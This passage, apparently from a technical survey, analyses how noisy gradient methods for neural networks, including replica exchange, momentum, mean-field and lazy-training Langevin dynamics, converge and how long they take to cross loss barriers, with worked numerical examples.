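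If the hot copy has the lower loss, the exchange always takes place. If its loss is higher by 0.02, with β_hot = 50 and β_cold = 100, the exchange has probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The rule comes from the joint density of all copies, which is the product of the factors exp(−βᵢF(wᵢ)). Exchanging two copies multiplies this density by the exponential in the rule, so exchanges leave every copy's Boltzmann distribution unchanged.

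Neighbouring temperatures have to be close enough for exchanges to succeed. For a quadratic loss, if neighbouring values of β differ by a factor of 1 + √(2/d), the exponent in the rule averages about −1 and roughly half of the exchanges succeed. The number of copies needed to cover a hundredfold range of β then grows like √d, from about 36 for 100 parameters to 3,260 for a million. Each set of parameters moves up and down the ladder at random, so with K copies it needs of order K² rounds of exchanges to get from one end to the other, or about ten million rounds for a million parameters. This is a lot of computation, but it is polynomial in d.

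Such a ladder helps only if the hot copies find the right valley. Lee, Risteski and Ge proved in 2018 that simulated tempering, a related method in which a single run moves up and down the ladder, works for mixtures of Gaussians with identical shapes and unknown centres. Heating widens all valleys of the same shape by the same factor, so no valley's share becomes negligible. The running time is polynomial in d and 1/p, where p is the smallest share of any valley at the target temperature. This bound is weaker for optimisation, because a valley whose floor is h above the lowest has a share of about e^(−βh), so 1/p grows exponentially with β. The bound may be pessimistic, since an optimiser doesn't need to visit the higher valleys in the correct proportion.

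Replica exchange can fail when valleys have different widths. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber proved in 2009 that it takes exponentially long for two Gaussians of equal mass and unequal width, for any sensible choice of temperatures. Suppose the narrow Gaussian is half as wide along each of the d parameters. At a fraction s of the target β, its mass is 2^(−(1−s)d) times that of the wide one. At half the target β, that ratio is about 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 parameters and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ for 1,000. Hot copies therefore almost never enter the narrow valley, and colder copies cannot cross the barrier to reach it, so adding intermediate temperatures does not help.

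The same problem arises for the narrow global minimum considered earlier, which lies next to a wide and slightly higher valley. Replica exchange therefore removes the exponential dependence on d only for landscapes in which the deep valley still holds a reasonable share of the probability at temperatures where the barriers are low. Nobody has shown that neural network losses have this property.

### Momentum

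The momentum methods mentioned earlier follow a version of the Langevin equation with a velocity V:

dW = V dt, dV = −∇F(W) dt − ζV dt + √(2ζ/β) dB.

The constant ζ is the friction. In the long run, W and V have a density proportional to exp(−β(F(w) + ‖v‖²/2)), so the parameters have the same Boltzmann distribution as before. Momentum can make settling within a valley much faster. Along a direction with curvature 0.0001, ordinary Langevin dynamics needs a time of about 10,000 to settle, while momentum with well-chosen friction needs about 100.

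Leaving a valley is a different matter. Lee, Ramil and Seo (2025), in *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process*, proved the law for the mean crossing time with momentum in a landscape with two valleys. The formula is the same as for ordinary Langevin dynamics, except that

μ′ = (√(ζ² + 4μ) − ζ)/2

replaces μ, the size of the negative curvature at the saddle. The factor exp(βΔ) does not change, because the velocity adds an energy that is zero at both the minimum and the saddle. The determinants do not change either, so a narrow pass in many dimensions lengthens the wait by the same factor as before.

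For a flat saddle with μ = 0.0001 and friction ζ = 0.01, μ′ is 0.0062 and the crossing time is about 62 times shorter. With a barrier of 0.1, lowering β by 41 would have the same effect. The gain is useful at β = 100 but negligible at β = 50,000.

Third-order Langevin dynamics adds another variable between the noise and the velocity, which makes the path of the parameters even smoother. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Law for the Hypoelliptic Third-Order Langevin Diffusion*, derive its crossing time and find that again only the number in place of μ changes, while the exponent remains βΔ. This number is the positive root of a cubic equation and is always larger than μ′ under the same scaling. With all constants equal to 1, it is 0.755, compared with μ′ = 0.618, so crossings take about 18 per cent less time.

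The third-order method brings a larger improvement in the number of steps proven sufficient for annealing, because its smoother paths allow larger steps for the same accuracy. In the annealing example with r = 1/12 and the best choice of c, dividing the failure probability by ten multiplies the existing upper bound on the number of steps by 10²⁴ for ordinary Langevin dynamics, 10¹⁸ for an earlier momentum method and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the third-order method. Since these are upper bounds, the actual differences between the methods could be smaller or larger.

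In their annealing paper, Wang and Zhu also trained small two-layer tanh networks, with 88 parameters on synthetic data and 248 on real data. Both momentum methods reached the best valley more often than ordinary Langevin dynamics, and the third-order method had the highest estimated success rate. The experiments suggest a practical benefit at this size but do not test how the advantage changes with d. In the theory, momentum does not change the exponential dependence on d, since the required β and the barriers are the same.

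## Wide layers treated as a distribution of neurons

Adding neurons to a layer adds parameters but need not slow noisy training. Mean-field Langevin dynamics describes noisy gradient descent on a very wide layer as the motion of a distribution over neurons. Its convergence rate still falls exponentially as the noise gets weaker, but the exponent depends on the landscape in which a single neuron moves, not on the layer's width.

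### Convexity in the distribution of neurons

Consider a two-layer network that averages N neurons,

f(x) = (1/N) Σ φ(θᵢ, x),

where θᵢ contains the d₁ parameters of neuron i, so d = Nd₁. In a simple case, φ(θ, x) = tanh⟨θ, x⟩. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the output depends only on how they are distributed over the d₁-dimensional space of θ. For an infinitely wide layer with density p, the output is f_p(x) = ∫ φ(θ, x) p(θ) dθ. With a loss function ℓ and weight decay, the training loss is

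F(p) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_p(xⱼ), yⱼ) + (γ/2) ∫ ‖θ‖² p(θ) dθ.

The output is linear in p, so F is convex in p whenever ℓ is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Suppose network A outputs 1 and network B outputs −1 on an example with target 0. A network that takes half its neurons from each outputs 0. Averaging the weights of A and B neuron by neuron does not guarantee an output of 0, because φ is not linear in θ. All N! orderings of the neurons correspond to the same p, so they are not separate minima of F over p.

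Convexity alone does not make gradient descent succeed. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously through the space of θ and cannot take a neuron out of one region and put it into another, so neurons can still get stuck. Noise allows them to reach every region eventually. Working independently, Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved how fast the noisy dynamics converges. It minimises

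J(p) = F(p) + (1/β₁) ∫ p log p,

which is the loss plus the temperature 1/β₁ times the negative entropy of p. In a network with N neurons, the corresponding update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηN∇F + √(2η/β₁) ξᵢ,

where ∇F is the gradient with respect to θᵢ. The factor N compensates for the small influence of one neuron, whose gradient is of order 1/N.

This is SGLD with step size Nη and inverse temperature β = Nβ₁. For a fixed β₁, the total β therefore grows with the width. The quadratic formula for the mean excess loss becomes

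d/(2β) = Nd₁/(2Nβ₁) = d₁/(2β₁),

so widening the layer does not raise it. The width also cancels from the barrier exponent. If moving one neuron to a better place raises the loss by Δ₁/N on the way, then βΔ = Nβ₁ · Δ₁/N = β₁Δ₁, as in the average of a hundred double wells.

### The landscape of a single neuron

Let ℓ′ be the derivative of ℓ with respect to the output, and define

V_p(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ′(f_p(xⱼ), yⱼ) φ(θ, xⱼ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖².

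Up to a constant, V_p(θ) is the rate at which F changes when a small share of the neurons moves to θ. Its gradient at θᵢ equals N∇F, so every neuron follows an ordinary Langevin equation in the landscape V_p. The landscape changes as the other neurons move, because their movement changes f_p.

If V_p stayed fixed, the neurons would settle into the Boltzmann distribution

p̂(θ) = exp(−β₁V_p(θ))/Z_p.

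Nitanda and colleagues call p̂ the proximal Gibbs distribution of p. The minimiser p* of J is its own proximal Gibbs distribution, because at p* the neurons are at equilibrium in the landscape they create.

The convergence proof needs a log-Sobolev inequality for p̂, with the same constant α for every p. For the logistic loss and neurons with |φ| ≤ K, Chizat shows that

α ≥ γβ₁ exp(−2Kβ₁).

Weight decay alone gives a Gaussian with constant γβ₁. The rest of V_p lies between −K and K, so its contribution to the exponent β₁V_p varies by at most 2Kβ₁. This can reduce the constant by at most a factor of exp(2Kβ₁). Neither N nor d₁ appears in the resulting bound.

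The same argument gives a far worse bound when applied to all the parameters at once. The network's output lies between −K and K, so the logistic loss on an example can vary by K, and with β = Nβ₁ this gives a factor of exp(−NKβ₁). For 1,000 neurons with K = β₁ = 1, this factor is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, compared with e⁻², or about 0.14, for the landscape of a single neuron.

### The convergence proof

Along the dynamics, J falls at the rate

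dJ/dt = −(1/β₁²) I(p‖p̂),

where I is the relative Fisher information. By the log-Sobolev inequality, I(p‖p̂) is at least 2αD(p‖p̂). It remains to show that the relative entropy D(p‖p̂) is large whenever J is far above its minimum, and this is where convexity matters.

Because F is convex, it lies above its linear approximation at p, which gives

F(p) − F(p*) ≤ ∫ V_p (p − p*) dθ.

By the definition of p̂, V_p equals −(1/β₁) log p̂ plus a constant, and the constant integrates to zero. Adding the entropy terms to both sides gives

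J(p) − J(p*) ≤ (1/β₁)( D(p‖p̂) − D(p*‖p̂) ) ≤ (1/β₁) D(p‖p̂).

Together, the three steps imply that at time t the gap J(p) − J(p*) is at most exp(−2αt/β₁) times its initial value. If F is linear in p, the neurons do not interact, and the result reduces to the earlier one for the ordinary Langevin equation. Convexity also gives the lower bound J(p) − J(p*) ≥ D(p‖p*)/β₁, so the distribution of neurons converges to p* as the gap goes to zero.

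Nitanda and colleagues extended the proof to discrete steps. They also showed that D(p‖p̂)/β₁ equals the duality gap of the training problem, which is the difference between J(p) and a lower bound on J(p*) that can be estimated from p. One can therefore check how close training is to the optimum without knowing the optimal value. They tested this on a tanh network with 1,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 examples with five inputs at β₁ = 100, and J(p) and the lower bound nearly met towards the end of training. Chizat's bound on α for squared error was far too pessimistic for this small problem, since at this temperature it contains a factor of at most e⁻²⁰⁰, which would put the guaranteed time beyond 10⁸⁰.

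### Networks of finite width

A real layer has a finite number of neurons, N. Even if they were independent samples from p*, the layer's output would vary around f_p* with a variance proportional to 1/N. If the loss is half the squared error and each neuron's output has variance 1, this adds 1/(2N) to the mean loss, or 0.0005 at a width of 1,000. The neurons also influence one another during training, so their errors could accumulate. The bounds available to Nitanda and colleagues in 2022 grew exponentially with training time, which made them useless for long runs.

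Later that year, Chen, Ren and Wang proved for exact gradients and continuous time that the error stays of order 1/N however long training runs. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, added finite steps and minibatches. They apply the objective to the joint distribution of all N neurons and divide by N, so that it is comparable with J. After k steps, its excess over J(p*) is at most the sum of four terms:

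- the initial excess times exp(−αηk/(2β₁));
- an error from the step size, which vanishes as η goes to zero;
- an error from minibatch noise;
- a finite-width error of 4Cβ₁/(αN), where C does not depend on N or k.

For a fixed temperature, the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows roughly like β₁/(α²ε), apart from logarithms and smoothness constants, and doesn't depend on N. The minibatch size must grow like β₁/(αε), or only like β₁ + √(β₁/(αε)) if the gradients are smooth enough. With α = 0.001, β₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two minibatch expressions equal 100,000 and about 320. The minibatch bound of Raginsky and colleagues was 10²⁰ for the same ε and a gap of 0.001.

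The finite-width error contains a term of order 1/(αβ₁N), so this bound can require a very wide layer. With K = 1, β₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, Chizat's lower bound on α is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that value of α, reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 50 billion neurons, even if all other constants equalled 1. *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (2024) removes α from the finite-width error in the objective for training problems of this kind, but the number of steps still depends on α.

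### The exponential in the temperature

With Chizat's bound on α, the time needed to reduce the gap in J by a factor of e is at most

β₁/(2α) ≤ exp(2Kβ₁)/(2γ).

For K = 1, the exponential is about 7 at β₁ = 1, about 5 × 10⁸ at β₁ = 10 and about 10⁸⁷ at β₁ = 100.

How large β₁ must be depends on the size of a neuron. The minimiser of J differs from the minimiser of F because of the entropy term. To bound the difference, Chizat blurs the best distribution of neurons with a little Gaussian noise and compares the rise in F with the gain in entropy. Keeping track of the dimension in this argument gives an excess loss of at most

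(d₁/(2β₁)) log(eLβ₁s²),

where L is the smoothness constant of V_p and s² is the mean square of a neuron's parameters under p*. This is the general bound of Raginsky and colleagues with d₁ and β₁ in place of d and β. Widening the layer therefore adds nothing to the exponent, but adding inputs does. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a neuron that reads the whole image has 3,073 parameters, including a bias. Setting d₁/(2β₁) to 0.01 requires β₁ ≈ 154,000, and exp(2Kβ₁) then has more than 133,000 digits for K = 1.

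Lowering the temperature gradually does not avoid the exponential. Suppose α is at least a constant times exp(−sβ₁), as it is for the logistic loss with s = 2K. Chizat lets β₁ grow like (log t)/c for some c > s. The distribution then approaches the minimiser for the current temperature at a polynomial rate in t, but the temperature itself falls so slowly that the guarantee for the loss is only

F(p) − inf F ≤ C′ (log log t)/(log t).

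The ratio is 0.19 at t = 10⁶ and 0.12 at t = 10¹², and it reaches 0.01 only at about t = 10²⁸¹. Faster cooling can fail, as in ordinary annealing.

In practice, faster cooling can still help. Chizat used 50 particles to match a set of ten random points on a two-dimensional torus, a problem with the same convex structure. The temperature was 20/(t + 1) at iteration t, and he switched off the noise at iteration 800. Over ten experiments, the average final loss was lower than with noiseless gradient descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima. Each particle had only two dimensions, so it is unclear how such a schedule performs for neurons with many inputs.

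*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (2024) uses a schedule that lowers the temperature in stages, with the more modest target of a loss within a fixed factor of the minimum. If the lowest possible loss is 0.1 and the factor is 2, the target is a loss of at most 0.2. The bilevel approach separates the output weights, which may be positive or negative, from the neurons. Solving an inner problem gives the best output weights for the current neurons, while the noisy dynamics moves the neurons.

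The analysis of this annealing procedure assumes that V_p is at most a constant times the current loss, so the landscape of a single neuron flattens as the loss falls. If β₁ doubles each time the loss halves, the product of β₁ and the barrier height stays about the same, and the number of stages grows only logarithmically as the minimum loss gets smaller. However, β₁ starts at the dimension of a neuron, so a bound based on the height of V_p can still be exponential in that dimension.

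### Learning functions of a few directions

The mean-field results also show how many training examples a network needs. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, study targets that depend on the input only through k unknown directions, with k fixed and small. Such a target is called a multi-index model. They train a two-layer network with noise and weight decay, using a smooth, bounded approximation of ReLU. The number of examples it needs is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the effective dimension

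d_eff = (total variance of the input) / (average variance along the k relevant directions).

If all directions have the same variance, d_eff equals the number of inputs. A sample size of this order is the best possible, because the algorithm has to identify k directions in that space. An earlier guarantee for neural networks, proved by Francis Bach in 2017, requires a number of examples that grows like the number of inputs to the power (k + 3)/2. For 1,000 inputs and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier guarantee requires a billion examples and the newer one about 1,000.

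The computation required is far greater. Learning the target accurately requires β₁ to be roughly proportional to d_eff, and the bound on 1/α grows exponentially with β₁. Both the width and the number of steps in the guarantee therefore grow like exp(Õ(d_eff)).

Some of this exponential computation may be unavoidable. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point to a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. For some multi-index targets, these algorithms need exponential computation if the number of examples is only proportional to the number of inputs. But variants of SGD can learn polynomials of a single direction from nearly as few examples without exponential computation. The computation in the mean-field guarantee is exponential because the guarantee covers hard targets as well as easy ones.

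Unequal variances can make d_eff much smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 input directions have variance 1 and the remaining one has variance 101. If the target depends only on the high-variance direction, d_eff is 10,100/101 = 100. If it depends only on one of the others, d_eff is 10,100 and the large variance does not help. Even d_eff = 100 gives e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, before including the constants in the exponent. Raising the large variance to 10,001 lowers d_eff to about 2 when the target depends only on that direction. In general, the guarantee becomes quasi-polynomial (faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential) when d_eff grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

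Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtain a polynomial guarantee by restricting the weights of each neuron to the unit sphere. Diffusion on a high-dimensional sphere mixes quickly, and the log-Sobolev constant of the uniform distribution grows in proportion to the dimension d₁. For a suitably smooth loss and activation, the constant of p̂ satisfies

α ≥ ϱd₁ − Aβ₁,

where ϱ measures the curvature of the sphere and A bounds the curvature of V_p. So the noise overcomes every barrier quickly as long as β₁ stays below ϱd₁/A.

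Whether this β₁ is large enough depends on how widely the neurons of a good solution are spread over the sphere. Let H be the relative entropy between such a solution and the uniform distribution. Reaching an excess loss of ε requires β₁ = H/ε, and the theorem applies if H is at most εϱd₁/(2A). With d₁ = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and ϱ = A = 1, the limit is H = 50. A solution with neurons spread evenly over half the sphere has H = log 2, or about 0.69, which is well within the limit. If all the neurons must lie within 30 degrees of one direction, H is about 700, which is far above it.

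In the examples that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues verify, the condition excludes targets that depend on a fixed number of directions. They leave open whether the spherical method can learn such targets efficiently. Their polynomial bound applies to an infinitely wide layer in continuous time. They expect the computation needed with finite width and finite steps to be polynomial too, but have not proved it.

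### Convergence near the optimum

The log-Sobolev constant α determines the guaranteed rate of convergence from any reasonable start. Wang and Chizat (2026) prove in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* that near the optimum, the spectral gap λ of p* determines the rate instead. Under smoothness conditions, if the chi-square divergence from p* starts small enough, it decays at a rate arbitrarily close to 2λ/β₁. If a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α also holds for every p̂, nearly all runs eventually reach this faster rate.

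Interaction between neurons may initially increase the chi-square divergence. Wang and Chizat therefore combine it with a weaker measure that gives more weight to slowly decaying differences. In the equation for this measure, the interaction can only speed up the decay because F is convex, and the remaining terms are negligible close to p*.

For squared error, they also state how close the start must be. The initial divergence may be at most

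(λu/(2β₁M₁))²,

where M₁ bounds the derivatives of the interaction between two neurons and u is the fraction of the rate that one gives up. With λ/β₁ = 0.001, M₁ = 1 and u = 0.1, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. If λ is exponentially small, so is this neighbourhood, and the theorem doesn't bound how long training takes to enter it.

Replacing α with λ also leaves the exponential dependence on barriers in place. In the landscapes that Menz and Schlichting analysed, the two constants differ by at most a factor of order β. Interaction between the neurons could make the true rate faster than 2λ/β₁, and Wang and Chizat conjecture an exact formula for it. For half the squared error and neurons with |φ| ≤ 1, applying their formula to the slowest-decaying difference in the landscape of p* gives a rate that can exceed 2λ/β₁ by a factor of at most 1 + β₁. At β₁ = 100 this factor is 101, which is negligible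 if a barrier makes λ smaller than 10⁻²⁰. So if the conjecture holds, a single-neuron barrier at the optimum delays convergence to p* exponentially, though the loss may settle sooner if the slow difference barely affects the network's output.

### Depth, scaling and temperature in practice

Nearly all these results concern two-layer networks, because the output of such a network is linear in the distribution of its neurons. In a deeper network, the output of one layer passes through the next, so the loss is generally not convex in the distributions of all layers together.

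Even for two layers, the assumptions exclude the usual neuron aσ(⟨b, x⟩) with a trainable output weight a, because its output is unbounded. Chizat shows that boundedness is not necessary, but his example of an unbounded neuron, with output ⟨θ, x⟩², requires strong weight decay. ReLU also violates the smoothness conditions.

The mean-field network also differs from common practice in that it divides the sum over its N neurons by N and multiplies the gradients by N. Standard initialisations usually give this sum weights of order 1/√N, which lets a very wide network fit the data while its neurons hardly move. Researchers call this lazy training. Under the mean-field scaling, neurons have to move substantially, so they can learn useful features, but the mean-field convergence theory does not automatically apply to networks trained in the standard way.

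The guarantee is independent of width only if β₁ stays fixed. At the temperature of a Bayesian posterior, β = n, so the inverse temperature per neuron is β₁ = n/N, which falls as the layer widens. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 neurons, β₁ is 50 and the quadratic formula d₁/(2β₁) gives an excess loss of about 31. With 50,000 neurons, β₁ is 1 and the excess is about 1,500. Much of this excess can come from the weight-decay penalty, but the entropy term also shifts the distribution of neurons away from the one that fits the data best. Chizat warns that the entropy term may harm the network's statistical performance, and that the theory does not explain why training without noise often succeeds.

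For deep networks, Tsipory and colleagues bound the training loss directly along the noisy dynamics, without using the log-Sobolev constant. The decay rate in their bound does not depend on the temperature.

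## Guarantees that do not require reaching equilibrium

As the double well (w² − 1)² showed, a run can reach the lowest loss long before the population of runs settles into the Boltzmann distribution. Guarantees based on the spectral gap include this settling time, even when settling does not affect the loss. Other proofs avoid this extra time by bounding a hitting time or following the loss directly.

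### Bottlenecks outside a target set

*A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2017) bounds the number of steps SGLD needs to enter a target set U. Its version of SGLD cancels any step that would leave a bounded region and returns the best parameters it has visited.

For a set A of parameters, let π⁺(A) be the mass of a thin layer around A, divided by the layer's thickness. The restricted Cheeger constant is the smallest value of

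π⁺(A)/π(A)

over all sets A that lie outside U. If it is small, some region outside the target holds much more probability than its surroundings, and runs can get stuck there. For small enough step sizes, the number of steps is at most a polynomial in d, β and the other constants, divided by the fourth power of the restricted Cheeger constant.

The ordinary Cheeger constant, which is closely related to the spectral gap, is the smallest ratio over all sets A with at most half the mass. For the double well at β = 20, A can be a whole valley, which gives a ratio of about 10⁻⁸. If U contains all points with a loss below 0.1, a set outside U cannot include the bottom of either valley, where most of the mass lies, and the restricted constant is at least 0.6. But if one valley were higher and U contained only the bottom of the lower one, A could be the whole higher valley, and the restricted constant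 would be exponentially small.

To show that the restricted constant is not small, Zhang and colleagues choose an escape direction −φ(w) at every point outside U. For a smooth vector field φ of length at most 1, the constant is at least the smallest value outside U of

β⟨φ, ∇F⟩ − div φ,

provided that small moves along −φ stay in the region. Let G be the largest gradient length and choose φ = ∇F/G, so that the escape direction is straight downhill. The expression becomes (β‖∇F‖² − ΔF)/G. If U contains all points with a gradient shorter than g, the constant is at least βg²/(2G) once β reaches 2L/g², where L bounds the sum of the absolute curvatures in all d directions. With curvatures of up to 1 and g = 0.1, this means β = 200d. SGLD then reaches a point with a small gradient in polynomial time.

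Such a point could still be a saddle. Zhang and colleagues add a second component to φ that points along directions of negative curvature. This extends the result to approximate local minima, which have a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature. The guaranteed loss is roughly that of the worst approximate local minimum, so the theorem does not establish global optimality.

SGLD also escapes, in polynomial time, from local minima that a change of 1/β in the loss would remove. If two losses differ by at most h everywhere, their restricted constants differ by a factor of at most exp(2βh). For h = 1/β, this factor is e², and its fourth power multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 3,000. At the β needed for an excess loss of 0.01 with a million parameters, 1/β is only 2 × 10⁻⁸.

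Zhang and colleagues use this result to compare the training loss with the population loss, which often has fewer local minima. If the largest difference h between the two losses is small enough, SGLD on a smoothed training loss reaches an approximate local minimum of the population loss, with an additional error of at most 5h.

For linear classifiers, Langevin dynamics can provably reach a near-global minimum under certain assumptions about the data. The loss is the fraction of examples the classifier gets wrong, which has zero gradient almost everywhere and is NP-hard to minimise for general data. The proof assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and that label errors become less random away from the true boundary. Under these assumptions, moving the weights towards the true classifier lowers the population loss from almost everywhere, which gives the algorithm a direction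 in which to escape poor solutions. An earlier polynomial-time method tolerated errors in at most 1.8 labels per million, whereas this one allows any error rate below one half away from the boundary. The required sample size grows as the fourth power of the number of input features and the inverse fourth power of the permitted excess error.

The analysis does not cover models large enough to memorise their training data. For example, a network that memorises random labels for ten classes has a training loss near 0 but a population loss of at least log 10 (about 2.3). The condition β ≤ 1/h then limits β to 0.43.

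### A potential that falls until the target is reached

Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan (2024), in *Langevin Dynamics*, take the near-global minima as the target. With the lowest loss set to zero, they look for a Lyapunov potential, a function Φ ≥ 1 that satisfies

⟨∇Φ, ∇F⟩ ≥ rΦ + (1/β)ΔΦ

wherever the loss exceeds ε, for some rate r > 0. Like the Lyapunov function that Raginsky and colleagues used to bound λ, Φ(W) then falls on average. Its relative rate of decline is at least r until the run reaches the target, so exp(rt)Φ(W(t)) cannot rise on average before then. Writing τ for the hitting time, this gives

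E[exp(rτ)] ≤ Φ(W(0)),

and the mean hitting time is at most log Φ(W(0))/r.

Such a potential exists whenever π satisfies a Poincaré inequality at a β of order d/ε. Φ(w) can be the mean of exp(rτ) over runs started at w, with r at least min(λ, 1/2)/(8β). An exponentially small spectral gap therefore still gives an exponentially long guaranteed time. This guarantee can be far too pessimistic, since the double well has a potential with r much larger than the bound computed from its gap. However, earlier work shows that if the set of near-global minima is connected, the existence of such a potential implies a Poincaré inequality.

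The improvement is in the powers of d, λ and ε. Chen and colleagues follow Φ from one step to the next, so minibatch errors with mean zero cancel to first order and need not shrink with the gap. For a smooth, dissipative loss with λ ≤ 1, the number of stochastic gradients is at most of order

max( d³/λ³, d²/(λ²ε²) ),

up to logarithms. For d = 1,000, λ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, this is 10²⁷. By their calculation, the 2021 analysis of Zou, Xu and Gu requires at least 10⁴⁴, or 10³⁴ with a more economical way of turning sampling guarantees into optimisation guarantees. For much smaller gaps, the older analysis may need fewer steps, because its count can grow like 1/λ² instead of 1/λ³.

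Guarantees based on hitting times still require a β of order d/ε, because Boltzmann samples with a loss far below the average are very rare.

Chen and colleagues obtain a step count of order 1/ε², with no explicit dependence on d, under a stronger condition that replaces rΦ in the inequality with the loss itself wherever the loss exceeds ε. Integrating over time then shows that the average of this loss over a run of length t is at most Φ(W(0))/t. But Φ can be as large as the total loss that accumulates before the run reaches the target. If a run is stuck behind a barrier for a time T at a loss of 0.1, Φ at its start is at least 0.1T, so an exponentially long delay makes Φ, and therefore the bound, exponentially large.

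### Lazy training with noise

A proof can avoid the spectral gap entirely if it shows that the loss keeps falling along the path the parameters take. For squared error, this depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Let u be the vector of a network's n prediction errors, so that F = ‖u‖²/(2n), and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of its n outputs. The NTK is K = JJᵀ. Without noise, gradient descent in continuous time gives

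dF/dt = −uᵀKu/n² ≤ −(2λ_K/n)F,

where λ_K is the smallest eigenvalue of K. As long as λ_K stays above a positive constant, the loss falls exponentially to zero and the parameters meet no barrier on the way. This requires at least as many parameters as examples, since otherwise the n gradients cannot be linearly independent.

In lazy training, the parameters move so little that K hardly changes. One way to ensure this is to multiply the network's output by a large factor A and start it at zero. The parameters then have to move only a distance of order 1/A to fit the data.

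*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) extends this argument to noisy training. As long as the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point, the expected excess loss falls exponentially. The probability of leaving this neighbourhood by any given time is of order 1/A. Runs that leave may have a high loss and add an error of order A^(−1/q) to the bound, where q can be any number above 1.

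The noise in their equation imitates minibatch noise and vanishes at a perfect fit, although they call the method SGLD. The constant isotropic noise of the Langevin equation would move d parameters away by a distance of about √(2dt/β) in time t, which is 6.3 for a million parameters, β = 50,000 and t = 1. Without weight decay, this distance can keep growing.

In an experiment with 800 examples and a tanh network of width 600, Oberweis and Cayci compared values of A between 1/8 and 256. For larger A, the weights stayed closer to their starting point and the smallest eigenvalue levelled off above zero, whereas at A = 1/8 the eigenvalue kept falling. The guaranteed decay of the loss was slow because the eigenvalue was small from the start. At the reference rate they plot, the loss would take about 790,000 steps to fall by a factor of e.

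### Rare events at initialisation stay rare

Tsipory and colleagues control the NTK under constant noise without keeping the parameters near their starting point. With their weight decay, π is proportional to exp(−βF)p₀, where p₀ is again the distribution of the initial weights and F no longer includes the penalty.

Their main tool is easiest to see for a loss that never exceeds a constant F_max. At the start, the ratio p₀/π is Z exp(βF), where Z is the mean of exp(−βF) under p₀. This ratio is at most Z exp(βF_max). Because the dynamics leaves π unchanged, the largest value of p/π cannot rise over time. At every later time, therefore,

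p ≤ Z exp(βF_max) π = exp(β(F_max − F)) p₀ ≤ exp(βF_max) p₀.

An event with probability δ at initialisation thus has a probability of at most exp(βF_max)δ at any point in training. For βF_max = 100, the probability of an event that starts at 10⁻⁵⁰ never rises above 3 × 10⁻⁷. The bound gets stronger as the noise increases, and it holds however far the weights move.

Squared error has no upper limit, so Tsipory and colleagues use Rényi divergences, a family of measures of the difference between p and π that depend on averages of p/π instead of its maximum. These cannot rise over time either, which they compare to the second law of thermodynamics. For any a > 1 and any non-negative function g, they obtain

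E[g(W(t))] ≤ ( E₀[exp(2(a−1)βF)] )^(1/(2a)) · ( E₀[g^(a/(a−1))] )^((a−1)/a),

where E₀ is the average at initialisation. To keep the first factor moderate, a − 1 has to be of order 1/β. An initial probability of δ then becomes at most a constant times δ^(1/(cβ)), for another constant c.

They apply this to the event that λ_K is small. For the usual scaling of weights and hidden layers of width N, λ_K is at least of order N at initialisation, except with probability about exp(−N/(n log n)), ignoring constants. During training, the probability that λ_K is smaller than this rises to at most about exp(−N/(βn log n)). With n = 1,000, β = 10,000 and N = 10⁹, the estimate rises from e^(−145,000) to 5 × 10⁻⁷. To keep it small, the width must therefore be at least of order βn, up to logarithms.

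Along the dynamics, the expected loss changes at the rate

dE[F]/dt = −E‖∇F‖² + (1/β)E[ΔF] − (1/β)E⟨∇F, ΛW⟩,

where Λ contains the inverse variances of the initial weights. The first term lowers the loss at a relative rate of at least 2λ_K/n. The second comes from the noise and the third from weight decay, and the same inequality limits both. The result is

E[F(W(t))] ≤ (E[F(W(0))] − F_∞) exp(−cNt/n) + F_∞,

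where F_∞ is a loss floor and c is a constant that depends on how distinct the inputs are. The decay rate does not contain β. Because the bound holds at all times, F_∞ also limits the average of F under the Boltzmann distribution itself, even if the runs take exponentially long to settle into it.

### Conditions, loss floors and widths

The theorem requires the following:

- Training follows the Langevin equation in continuous time, with exact gradients.
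- The network has a single output, no biases and a fixed number of hidden layers, and it minimises squared error.
- The activation is smooth, is zero at zero and has bounded first and second derivatives. In the last hidden layer, it must also be bounded.
- The inputs all have the same length and are distinct enough to give the network linearly independent features. The labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary.
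- A weight with initial variance v has a weight-decay strength of 1/(βv).
- β is at least of order n, and the width is at least of order βn, up to logarithms.

Tanh meets the conditions on the activation, while ReLU does not. Some conditions are only for convenience. For example, a different weight-decay strength would add a factor to the main inequality.

The table shows the floor once the network is wide enough, and the width needed to bring the floor below a fixed constant. It omits constants and logarithms. NTK scaling divides each layer's input sum by the square root of the number of inputs to that layer, and the weights start with a variance of order 1.

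| Network | Loss floor | Width | Width for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, usual scaling | n/β | n² | 2.5 billion |
| Several hidden layers, usual scaling | n²/β | n³ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Any fixed depth, NTK scaling | n²/β | n³ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |

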